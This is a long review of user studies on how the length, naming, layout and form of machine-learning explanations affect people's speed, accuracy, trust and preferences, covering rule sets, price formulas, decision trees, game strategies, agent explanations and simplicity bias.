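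There is even less evidence about the effect of length. None of these comparisons tested whether language models and people find the same explanations too long. There is reason to doubt that they do, since people struggle with long explanations partly because they lose their place, and a model can take in 50 rules at once without losing its place.

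## Which kinds of complexity slowed readers in the Harvard experiments?

An explanation can get longer by adding lines, lengthening them or introducing new vocabulary, and these changes may not slow a reader equally. A group at Harvard University, working with Been Kim of Google Brain, tried to measure the effect of each in two sets of experiments, published in 2018 and 2019.

### Food and medicine for aliens

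In the first set, Narayanan and colleagues told participants that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat in various settings. Each question showed some facts about an alien, the system's rules for that alien, and a meal that the system recommended. Participants had to say whether the meal fitted the facts and the rules, which is a verification task. Two of the rules in one question were, in simplified form:

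- If the alien is checking the news or coughing, it is windy.
- If it is windy and it is the weekend, the alien wants fruit and grains.

So if the alien is coughing on a Saturday and the system recommends an apple and some rice, the answer is yes. A dictionary on the screen listed the foods in each category, such as bagels, rice and pasta under grains.

Other participants saw the same puzzles with symptoms in place of settings and drugs in place of food. Each drug had an invented name that began with the same letter as its category, such as Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin for antibiotics. Because the logic was identical, any difference in results between the two versions would have to come from the subject matter or the participants.

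The researchers wrote the rules by hand, which let them control each property separately. They ran three experiments with each subject:

- **Size:** The rules had two, six or ten lines. The part of each rule that lists what the alien wants had up to two or up to five terms. Readers could skim the conditions for a relevant word, but they had to read this part in full.
- **New concepts:** The rules used between one and five new concepts, such as "windy". Each concept either had a name and a defining line of its own, or appeared unnamed, with its terms written out inside the rules that used it.
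- **Repeated terms:** The facts about the alien appeared in the rules between one and five times.

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk, 100 for each experiment, and analysed the answers of the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Each person answered 10 or 12 questions and was told to put accuracy first and speed second.

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the average time for a correct answer. The figures come from regressions, which fit a straight line to the results.

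| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.77 | 3.3 |
| One more term in what the alien wants | 1.34* | 1.68* |
| One more new concept | 8.44 | 4.6 |
| Leaving the concepts unnamed | −15.3 | −11.8 |
| One more repetition of the alien's facts | 2.4 | 2.13* |

The researchers made 30 comparisons of this kind, including those for accuracy and satisfaction. With so many, one or two would probably pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, so they applied a stricter test. The results marked with an asterisk did not pass the stricter test.

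Adding a concept slowed participants more than adding a line did, but participants needed every concept to reach the answer, whereas they could skip lines that didn't apply to the alien. When the concepts had names, each new one also added a line. New concepts may therefore have slowed participants partly by giving them more to work through, whether or not any of it was new vocabulary.

Participants also rated each explanation from one to ten. Each extra line lowered ratings by 0.17 points in the food setting and 0.19 in the medicine setting, so ten-line explanations rated about a point and a half lower than two-line ones. Repeated terms lowered ratings in both settings, but longer lines and new concepts clearly lowered them only for food. People rated the rules about a third of a point higher when the concepts had no names, though this difference did not pass the stricter test.

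Accuracy changed little. Only two effects passed the stricter test, both in the medical tasks: people made more mistakes as the number of lines rose and fewer as the number of concepts rose. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully. If so, the extra seconds people spent on new concepts may have helped them avoid mistakes.

### The follow-up with three tasks

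*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these results depended on the task by adding forward simulation and counterfactual questions to the verification task. In the simulation task, participants chose a meal or a drug themselves. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. The team recruited 900 people and analysed responses from 367 of them.

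New concepts again slowed readers considerably, adding 5.88 seconds each with food and 6.04 with medicine. Each new line added only 1.01 seconds with food and 1.17 with medicine, about a third of what it added in 2018. The reason isn't clear, but in the 2019 size experiment the facts about the alien appeared three times regardless of the number of lines, so readers may have been able to skip most of the extra lines. Repeating a term had no significant effect on how long readers took.

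Readers again used the rules faster when the concepts had no names, by 7.93 seconds with food and 13 seconds with medicine. None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy.

In the size experiment, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. But broadly the same kinds of complexity slowed people in all three tasks. Lage and colleagues infer that there may be general principles for designing explanations, and that researchers could study them with the quicker simulation task.

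The food and medicine questions were the same puzzles with different words, so the evidence for general principles is limited. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* describes another project, in which Lage used people's responses to choose among models learned from several datasets. The results tended to favour different proxies for interpretability on different datasets.

Based on the 2019 experiments, Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers designing algorithms that write rules should worry less about repetition and more about length and how an explanation introduces new concepts. One such algorithm, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, rewards rules that overlap little, which tends to reduce repetition.

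### Was it the name or the extra line?

Named concepts slowed readers, although both teams had expected them to save time. Naming a concept also adds a line to the rules, and extra lines slow readers too. Narayanan and colleagues pointed this out, but they thought the slowdown looked too large for the extra lines alone to explain.

The size experiments allow a rough check. The rules had an average of three concepts, so the named versions averaged three extra lines. The table shows three times the extra time per line beside the extra time people took when the concepts had names.

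| Experiment | Expected cost of three lines | Time lost with named concepts | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, food | 11.3 seconds | 15.3 seconds | 74% |
| 2018, medicine | 9.9 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 84% |
| 2019, food | 3.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds | 38% |
| 2019, medicine | 3.5 seconds | 13.0 seconds | 27% |

On this estimate, the extra lines could explain most of the delay in 2018 but well under half of it in 2019. The estimate is rough because it takes the time added per line from one experiment and applies it to different people in another.

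The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Participants could skip many of the lines in the size experiments, but they had to read every definition, so a definition probably added more time than an ordinary line. If each definition took 2.6 seconds with food and 4.3 with medicine, the extra lines would explain the whole delay in 2019. But names also shorten the remaining rules, which should save some time, so the delay from looking up a name might be larger than the table indicates. An experiment could separate the effect of looking up names from the effect of extra lines by adding the same number of lines to both versions.

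The experiments show that names slowed people down when each name saved little or no space. In 2019, each named concept appeared only twice outside its definition, so naming a concept that stands for two terms, as "windy" does, makes the rules longer in both terms and lines. The experiments therefore don't show that shorter rules slowed people down, or what would happen if a name replaced a long condition in 20 rules.

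"Windy" is also a poor name for "checking the news or coughing", because nobody could guess that meaning and anyone who relied on the word's ordinary meaning would be wrong. The health line's term "night illness" would at least give a new nurse a hint of what it means.

An experiment on computer code suggests how much the choice of name matters. Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, showed 113 people with some programming knowledge six short mathematical functions and asked them to say what each one did by giving it a name. One function calculated the variance of a list of numbers, which measures how spread out they are. Each function came in three versions:

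- One version did the calculation in a single long expression.
- Another split it into steps and stored the intermediate results under meaningless names, such as "tmp1" and "tmp2".
- The last had the same steps but used meaningful names, such as "n" for the number of items and "mean" for their average.

For two of the functions, fewer people answered correctly when the expression was split into steps with meaningless names, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the steps had meaningful names, more people answered correctly than with the single expression for five of the six functions, though the gain was usually small. The exception was the hardest function, which checks whether a triangle has a right angle. About 73 per cent of people recognised it when the steps had meaningful names, compared with 31 per cent when it was a single expression.

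Cates and colleagues conclude that splitting an expression doesn't help much unless the parts have good names. Their result may not fully apply to the alien rules, because programmers are used to named steps, and a name like "mean" is a clue to what the function does. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that named concepts always slow people down. The Harvard experiments tested something close to the worst case for naming, because the names were arbitrary and new to readers.

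### Finding the right line

Readers may also have been slower because definitions make the rules harder to scan. A reader who sees "coughing" in the facts must find the line that defines "windy", then search again for the rules that use that term. Lage and colleagues suggest that highlighting the alien's facts in the rules might remove the disadvantage.

Layout can change how long people take. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) gave 338 people the same 18 rules for predicting the risk of an invented disease. One group saw the rules as a plain list. The other groups saw them in a table with a column for each feature and the values shown as words, graphics, or both.

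People answered faster with the tables than with the list, although the tables took up more space. For one kind of question, they took a little over 40 seconds on average with the list and about 19 seconds less with any of the tables. For another kind, they were 7 to 11 seconds faster with the tables. Accuracy was about the same with every layout.

Narayanan and colleagues had seen something similar in their pilot studies, where colours, the position of each box on the screen, and the choice between rules and paragraphs all affected speed and accuracy. They used the arrangement that worked best. The extra time readers needed for each line therefore depended partly on the display, and a firm that printed the same rules in black and white might find a different delay.

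### Aliens leave no room for expertise

The alien stories prevented people from answering from what they already knew. When Yuan and colleagues tried rules about diabetes in a pilot study, participants could predict the answers by intuition, without paying much attention to the rules, so the researchers replaced features such as age with the names of minerals. In the Harvard experiments, the dictionary also meant nobody had an advantage from knowing which foods were grains or which drugs were antibiotics.

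Asking about fictional aliens made the comparison between kinds of complexity cleaner, but it also removed the differences in knowledge that can make one explanation suit a beginner and another an expert. Each question concerned a different alien, so participants had no reason to learn a concept and use it again, and in effect they all remained beginners.

Before comparing response times, the researchers subtracted each person's average from their times so that slow readers would not distort the results. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the rules, but the published coefficients then describe an average reader and can't show whether an extra line adds two seconds for one person and ten for another. The experiments show that some kinds of complexity slow readers more than others, but they were not designed to show whether readers differ in how much each kind slows them.

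Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) did find differences between people in a later experiment with sick aliens, reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They based their task on the one by Lage and colleagues, but gave some participants an AI's recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. Some people followed wrong recommendations much more often than others, and how often they did so in the first half of the session predicted how often they would in the second half.

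In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure answered fastest, and followed wrong advice most, when they saw the advice before making their own decision. People without time pressure didn't show this pattern. The study tested reliance on advice, not the length of rules, but it suggests that people can use the same material differently even when none of them has relevant knowledge. It also suggests that results from people working without a deadline may not apply to a nurse in a hurry.

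### Who passed the practice questions

The Harvard researchers left about a quarter of participants out of their analysis in 2018 and 59 per cent in 2019. In 2019, they excluded anyone who failed, in two attempts, to answer all three questions in a practice set correctly. The 2018 rule was similar. They also excluded a few people who had taken more than five or ten minutes over a single question.

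This was reasonable because some people on Mechanical Turk rush through studies to get paid, and their answers would have added noise. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) add in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, the conference paper on the follow-up, that real users of such a system would normally have some training. The researchers had designed the tasks for experts, which made them hard for the public.

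But the exclusion rule probably also removed people who tried and failed to follow the logic, who may be the people complexity affects most. That could help explain why changes to the logical rules had so little effect on accuracy. Most participants also lived in the United States or Canada and had a degree. The results therefore describe people who can already follow short logical rules, and an extra line or concept may well cause more difficulty for everyone else.

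Researchers still screen participants in this way. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), an experiment comparing rule-based explanations with ones that give each factor a weight, excluded 300 people from its analysis based on a comprehension screening.

### Is faster the same as easier?

In 2019, participants earned $3 for a task that took about 19 minutes on average, or roughly $9 an hour. Someone who finished in 15 minutes earned $12 an hour. Lage and colleagues warn that this incentive to finish quickly may be why people gave better ratings to the rules they could use quickly. A person who reads rules out of curiosity might prefer different ones.

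Participants were told to put accuracy first, which also affects how to interpret their response times. Lage and colleagues believe people kept working until they were fairly sure of the answer, so harder rules made them slower but not less accurate. With a strict time limit, the same difficulty might cause mistakes instead. In the pilot studies, people with a time limit were much less accurate because they guessed as time ran out rather than leave a question unanswered.

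Even so, a slow answer does not always mean poor understanding. The two measures did not always agree in the experiment on code. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested explanations of programs that learn by trial and error, and found that people who took longer in total tended to be slightly more accurate (a weak correlation of 0.325), perhaps because they were more careful.

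The Harvard experiments avoid part of this problem by timing only correct answers and comparing each person with their own average, so a naturally careful person doesn't make one set of rules look harder than another. But we can't tell from the times whether people spent the extra seconds finding the right line, remembering a definition or checking the answer. If they were checking, a designer who removed the concept to save six seconds might also make people less careful.

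## What happens to understanding when other kinds of explanation get longer?

In the alien experiments by Narayanan and others in the same Harvard group, longer rules mostly slowed readers down. Other researchers have varied the size of price formulas, decision trees, game strategies and robots' answers. Several measured how well people did with the explanations, and people did not always do worse with the longer ones.

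### Two weights or eight

The best case for brevity is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

The short version used two features, with weights of $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. An apartment with two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet came to $1.7 million before a fixed adjustment. The long version kept those two weights and added six more, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The team chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so differences in people's answers had to come from how the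 model looked.

Some people saw their model's weights, and others saw only the features the model used and the price it gave. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. Another group had no model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged 12 more. For each one, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, with dollar figures from the version of the paper published in 2021. The average selling price was $1.2 million.

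| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between their estimate and the model's price | Error in their estimate of the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
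| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The short explanation was much better for forward simulation, which here meant guessing the model's price. People who saw two weights were off by about half as much as people who saw eight. Those who saw eight even did worse than those who saw none, although they had everything they needed to calculate the price. Probably few of them did the eight multiplications and added up the results. The result held when the team repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole United States. The average error was $12,000 with two weights and $26,000 with eight.

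People also seem to have remembered the short model. In a pilot study, participants estimated the prices of new apartments before seeing the model's price. Those who had been shown the model's two weights made estimates closer to the model's price than other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had started using the weights themselves.

But understanding the model better didn't help people use it to price apartments. They would have made smaller errors on ordinary apartments by copying the model's price, so the team expected those with the short, visible model to stay closest to it. They stayed no closer than people with the long, hidden one. The errors in people's own estimates differed by at most $16,000 between the four versions, or about 1 per cent of the average price, whereas seeing the price from any version of the model reduced the error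 by more than $80,000.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers invented it because they knew the model would price it far too high. Its two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's price.

People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, though the researchers had expected seeing the weights to help people catch this mistake. The same thing happened in the second experiment. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they saw any model, and seeing the weights made no significant difference.

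One possible reason is that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment tested this on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Half saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people priced the apartment at $1.43 million on average if they saw the weights and $1.32 million if they didn't. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

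Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload. The effect of the warning fits that explanation, but the fourth experiment showed people only two weights, which is little information to cause overload. A visible calculation may instead make a price look justified. Whatever the reason, adding two sentences about the apartment solved most of the problem, whereas cutting the explanation further would have left people with almost nothing.

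The experiments tested one simple model on members of the public, and its long and short versions differed in more than length. The long version had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which made statistical sense but may have looked like an error. People with the short version may have wondered why the model left out six facts that they could see. These details probably don't account for all of the short version's advantage in forward simulation, which was large. Still, the conclusion that eight weights are harder than two is safer than any estimate of how much difficulty each extra weight adds.

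### How far into the tree?

A reader has to use every weight in the formula for every apartment, but only has to follow one path through a decision tree for each case. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Rok Piltaver and colleagues had 69 people answer 98 questions about decision trees. The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each question, the depth of the tree and how they drew it.

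The depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer the question mattered most, though researchers usually overlook it. This depth depends on the question as well as the tree. Suppose the courier firm draws its rules as a tree with the weather at the first branch and the size of the parcel at the second. On a calm day, the dispatcher reaches "bicycle" after one step. On a snowy day, they need two steps, although the number of leaves in the tree is the same.

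Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measures based on a tree's meaning as well as its shape, such as a weighted sum of the depths of its leaves. Two trees with the same number of leaves can get different scores on this measure.

Larger explanations can still be harder to understand. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Johan Huysmans and colleagues, compares decision trees, written rules and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. Larger models generally led to more mistakes and slower answers, though the connection was weaker in parts of the study. This is one of the few experiments that directly support the usual assumption about size, but format also made a clear difference. People answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with the tables.

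Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson got more mixed results the same year, when they asked people to compare trees and rule lists that several algorithms had learned from two data sets. People found trees more understandable than rules. For one data set, they also tended to find the more complex models less understandable, but the other did not show this clearly, and some larger models got better ratings than smaller ones. These results show that a model's size can't reliably predict whether people will call it understandable. The study measured opinions, so it can't show that people would have made fewer mistakes with the larger models.

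### When the missing part is what people need

People guessing a price need to follow one calculation, but people who want to control or correct a system need a mental model, a broader picture of how it works. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested how different explanations of a music recommender affected people's mental models.

They varied soundness, which is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers. If the recommender relies on a listener's favourite artists and on what similar listeners play, an explanation that mentions only the artists is sound but incomplete. One that mentions both but describes a simpler formula than the real one is more complete but less sound. Both properties contribute to faithfulness.

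Completeness helped people form accurate mental models more than soundness did. People who got certain kinds of additional information also thought the explanations were more worth their attention. When soundness was very low, people lost trust in the explanations and found the work more demanding. An oversimplified explanation can be hard to use when it doesn't match what the system visibly does.

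The study had only 17 participants, and the benefit came from particular kinds of information, so it doesn't justify adding all the information available. But it explains how the same kind of cut can help with one task and hurt with another. A listener who isn't told that the recommender uses other people's habits can't work that out from a clearer description of the artists.

Longer explanations can also be given in steps. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed accounts of the data behind an AI system, and asked people to criticise that data. People who got all the details at once did not give consistently better criticisms than those who got a summary. People who could open the details step by step took in significantly more than those with summaries, yet reported similar mental effort. The full account was the same length in both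 detailed versions, so the difference in effort between them would not have shown up in a word count.

### The cognitive window

In the studies so far, a poor explanation might waste people's time or fail to help. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, ask when an explanation leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. They define its effect as

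accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

A positive result means the explanation helped, and a negative one means it did harm. One conjecture is that rules learned by a machine help people only within a "cognitive window", which has two limits.

The limit on learning concerns how many possibilities a person has to search through to find the right rules. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn somewhat like their program, which builds rules by filling in templates. If there are m templates, k basic concepts and at most j conditions in a rule, the number of ways to write n rules is roughly

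mⁿ × k^((1 + j)n)

Their experiment used four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions per rule, so each additional rule multiplied the number of possibilities by 4 × 2³, or 32. Two rules allow 1,024 possibilities, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. A few more rules might be much harder to learn because the possibilities grow so quickly, even though nobody searches through them one by one. The conjecture is that an explanation will harm a group of people if the number of possibilities exceeds what they can handle, because they will learn only part of the explanation.

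The limit on use concerns the work of applying the rules afterwards. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by adding up the symbols in every step a computer would take to apply the rules. For instance, a noughts-and-crosses board counts as ten symbols, one for each of its nine squares and one for the board itself. Finding a single legal move takes 34 symbols. The researchers compare the total for applying the explanation with the total for solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. If the explanation saves no work, they expect it not to help, however easy it is to learn.

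### Testing the window with a game

Ai and colleagues first tried ordinary noughts and crosses with undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, but the explanations had no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed. So the team disguised it as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins match those of noughts and crosses exactly, but few people would recognise the game.

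A program learned how to win and the team turned its rules into text and pictures. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's territories in a possible winning set whose third territory is still free. In plain words, the strategies were:

- **To win in one move:** take the territory that completes a winning set.
- **To win in two moves:** make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, because your opponent can block only one of them.
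- **To win in three moves:** make a move that gives you one pair, such that after your opponent blocks it you can use the two-move strategy.

Participants answered 15 questions about which move to make, trained on nine positions, and then answered 15 more questions. During training, two groups learned which moves were right, but only one group got the explanations. The main comparison included 58 online workers, 29 in each group, whose scores on the first 15 questions were neither very high nor very low.

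Explanations made no clear difference for positions one move from a win. For positions two moves away, people who got explanations did significantly better than people who didn't. For positions three moves away, the two groups started at the same level, but the people who got explanations did worse afterwards than before.

This is what the window predicts. People would look for a winning move anyway, so explaining how saves them no work. The two-move strategy has a useful shortcut, counting pairs, and is short enough to learn. The three-move strategy uses the same shortcut but takes seven rules to write out in full. When Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe their strategies, nobody gave a complete and well-ordered description of the three-move strategy.

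The test is weaker than the close match suggests. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on learning from how much of the strategy people could describe afterwards, and put it at two rules for the online workers and four for a group of students. They then used those limits to explain scores from the same experiment. A stronger test would measure the limit in one group and predict the results of another. The student group can't be used for this because its analysis included only nine people, two of whom had learned without explanations.

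Three-move positions are also harder for everyone, with or without an explanation, but that alone wouldn't explain why reading the explanation made people do worse. Perhaps they remembered only "make one pair", which would be a bad strategy in many positions. If so, a longer explanation can do more harm than no explanation, because people act on the part they understood.

People may be able to follow a longer explanation if it is taught in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background merge sort, which sorts a list by merging shorter lists that are already in order. With the same material, people understood more if they learned to merge before they learned to sort than if the order was reversed. The suggested reason is that someone who can already merge has fewer possibilities to search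 through when learning to sort. They can then treat "merge these two lists" as a single step that needs no further explanation, much as an experienced nurse treats "night illness".

### The same logic in another form

The order of two lessons can matter when their content is fixed, and so can the form of a single explanation. Suppose the health line puts a caller through if at least two of three things are true: the caller has a fever, the caller has a cough, and it is night. It could write this in two ways:

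- **As rules:** put the caller through if there is a fever and a cough, or a fever and it is night, or a cough and it is night.
- **As a score:** give one point each for fever, cough and night, and put the caller through if the total is two or more.

Both versions give the same answer for every caller. The rules use six terms for the conditions and the score uses three, plus the points and the threshold. Most people would probably find the score easier to work out, but the rules show directly which combinations are enough.

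Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, ran a controlled experiment with these two forms, rules and scores. The rules were in disjunctive normal form, which means a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". People relied more on the model when it was shown as a score, but the score led to more serious errors.

The researchers then made the score look more complicated by using weights that were not whole numbers. The health line could do the same by giving 1.3 points for fever, 1.2 for cough and 1.4 for night, with a threshold of 2.4. Any two of the three would still be enough to reach the threshold, but one alone would not. With weights of this kind, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

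So the tidier-looking score led people to rely too much on a model, and extra decimal places, which carried no new information, removed much of the difference. This means that people may take an explanation's apparent simplicity as a sign that they can trust the model. It doesn't mean that designers should add decimals, because awkward weights are harder to apply by hand, and a dispatcher who had to predict the model's output would probably do better with whole numbers.

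### Shorter answers from software agents

Miller's work on contrastive explanation suggests that an answer can be shortened without changing its form by mentioning only what separates the action from the alternative the user had in mind. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) built a method for doing this and tested the resulting explanations on people. BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents are programs that choose actions using stored goals, conditions and preferences.

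One of his examples is an agent that fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the office kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" contains six items:

- The goal was kitchen coffee.
- A staff card was available.
- The agent had a card of its own.
- Ann, whose office has another coffee machine, was out.
- The agent ranks its own card above a colleague's.
- It ranks kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop.

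If the user asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two of the six remain: the agent had its own card, and it ranks its own above a colleague's.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans to see how much shorter this makes answers. Once full answers had more than about ten items, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. He then asked people about a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that searches for missing people. They saw three situations for each, with full answers, contrastive answers or no explanations. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who had failed attention checks or answered the trust questions inconsistently.

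People who got the shorter answers trusted both systems more than people who got the full ones. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for people who got the full answers. They were also more confident that the system had acted correctly in two of the six situations. They felt they understood it better in only one, and with six comparisons a single result like that could easily be chance. The two groups did not differ clearly on whether the answers were good or had the right amount of detail, and which answer people preferred varied with the situation.

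The shorter answers did not clearly increase trust or confidence compared with no explanation. In two situations, people who got the full answers were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got no explanation. Winikoff suggests that an answer that is too long or too complex may reduce confidence.

He also describes a case in which shortening the explanation may have removed something useful. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer explained why it hadn't thrown the pancake in the air instead. The answer didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which might have been what some people wanted to know. He recommends letting users state the alternative themselves.

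The experiment measured understanding only by people's own opinion of it. They didn't have to use the answers to predict the robot's next action or find a mistake in the drone's plan. Greater trust is good if the system deserves it, but people who trusted the price formula too much included part of the value of two implausible bathrooms in their estimates. A version of Winikoff's experiment in which the robot sometimes acted wrongly would show whether the short answers help people tell right actions from wrong ones.

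### The results by task

The table lists what each study varied and measured. "Better" and "worse" refer only to the measure in the same row.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Two or eight visible weights | Guessing the model's price | Much better with two |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Number of features, and weights shown or hidden | Accuracy of people's own estimates | Almost no difference |
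| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Weights shown or hidden | Correcting a large mistake | Worse with weights shown, unless people saw a warning or made their own estimates first |
| *What makes classification trees comprehensible* | Size, shape and layout of trees | Answers to questions about the tree | The depth needed for the question mattered most |
| *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* | Format and size | Accuracy, speed and confidence | Best with tables, and generally better with smaller models |
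| Allahyari and Lavesson | Trees and rule lists of different sizes | Ratings of understandability | Mixed, with some larger models rated higher |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Soundness and completeness | Accuracy of mental models | Better with more complete explanations |
| *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* | Amount of detail, given at once or in steps | Quality of criticism and mental effort | Details at once gave no consistent gain, and details in steps took no more effort than a summary |
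| Ai and colleagues | Explanations of one-, two- and three-move wins | Choosing the right move | No clear change for one move, better for two, worse for three |
| Ai and colleagues | Order of two lessons | Understanding of sorting | Better with the simpler lesson first |
| Skirzynski and colleagues | Equivalent rules or score | Reliance and quality of decisions | More reliance and more costly errors with the score |
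| Winikoff | Contrastive, full or no explanation | Trust, confidence and perceived understanding | Contrastive answers earned more trust than full ones, but no clear gain over none |

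## Do people understand best the explanations they prefer?

People trusted Winikoff's robot and drone more when they got the shorter answers, but they never had to use those answers. Someone can like an explanation, believe it or understand it without doing the other two. Suppose a customer asks the courier firm why her parcel came by van. She might believe "our routing system chose it" and still be unable to predict how her next parcel will come. She might understand the full rules well enough to predict which vehicle will bring each parcel, but suspect that the firm doesn't follow them. Or she might understand and believe the rules but prefer a less tedious explanation.

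Researchers often ask people only which explanation they prefer or accept, because this takes just one question. If people usually preferred the explanations they understood best, that question could replace most of the harder tests of understanding.

### One disease or two?

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) provides the best-known evidence that people like simple explanations. In its first experiment, an alien has purple spots and sore "minttels", an invented body part. One disease always causes both symptoms. A second causes only the soreness, a third causes only the spots, and nothing else causes either symptom. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96 per cent of people chose the single disease over the other two together.

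Choosing the single disease could be sensible, because if all three diseases are about equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one of them than two. Of those who chose it, 39 per cent gave a reason of this kind. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The disease that causes both symptoms always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two varied between groups of students. For one group, they were 610 and 620. If those two diseases occur independently, about 610 × 620 / 750 = 504 aliens have both, which makes the pair about ten times as likely as the single disease.

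Fewer students chose the single disease as the pair became more likely, but over a third still chose it when the pair was ten times as likely. Lombrozo found that, as a group, the students behaved roughly as if

odds of choosing one disease = 4 × P(one disease) / P(both others)

When the pair of diseases is twice as likely as the single disease, the odds of choosing the single disease are 4 × 1/2 = 2, so about two students in three choose it. The students would split evenly if about 200 aliens had both of the other diseases. The factor of 4 is an estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 6.

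The students' mathematical ability doesn't explain the result. A separate problem required the same kind of calculation, and 69 per cent of them could solve it, but these students were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the pair. Few people do such a calculation unprompted, however. In an earlier experiment, David Lagnado gave 20 computer science students the probability of having both diseases, so they didn't have to calculate it. None of them preferred the single disease when it was less likely. In Lombrozo's last experiment, people could also overcome the preference when the probabilities clearly favoured two diseases. She concludes that people use simplicity to judge what is likely when they lack clear information about the probabilities.

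The preference can also distort what people remember. In another of her experiments, people saw test results for 75 aliens per disease, a few at a time, and then explained Treda's symptoms. Those who attributed the symptoms to a single, unlikely disease tended to overestimate how common that disease had been.

These experiments measure simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation, which *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* calls node simplicity. This has little to do with length. Naming two diseases takes only a few more words than naming one, and an account of how a single disease produces both symptoms could fill a page. The results therefore don't show that people prefer shorter texts.

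### Overlooking what an explanation rules out

People may prefer a simpler explanation because they disregard part of it. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, described an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears only make the clock slow, and a winding malfunction only makes it skip. People then compared two explanations:

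- **Simple:** the clock has misplaced spring-plugs, but not worn gears or a winding malfunction.
- **Complex:** the clock has worn gears and a winding malfunction, but not misplaced spring-plugs.

If each fault occurs independently in 80 per cent of these clocks, the simple explanation has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 per cent, before anyone looks at the clock. The complex one has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 per cent, which is four times as high. Because either set of faults is certain to cause both problems, the complex explanation is still four times as likely once the problems appear.

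A reader who skips the words after "but not" gets the opposite answer, because misplaced spring-plugs occur in 80 per cent of clocks, while worn gears and a winding malfunction occur together in 64 per cent. In three studies with 982 people, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people favoured the simple explanation more than the probabilities justified, which they attribute to people ignoring the absent faults. The bias shrank when the scenario gave people a reason to think about those faults, for instance by saying that their absence caused something else.

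### Two people's preferences or four

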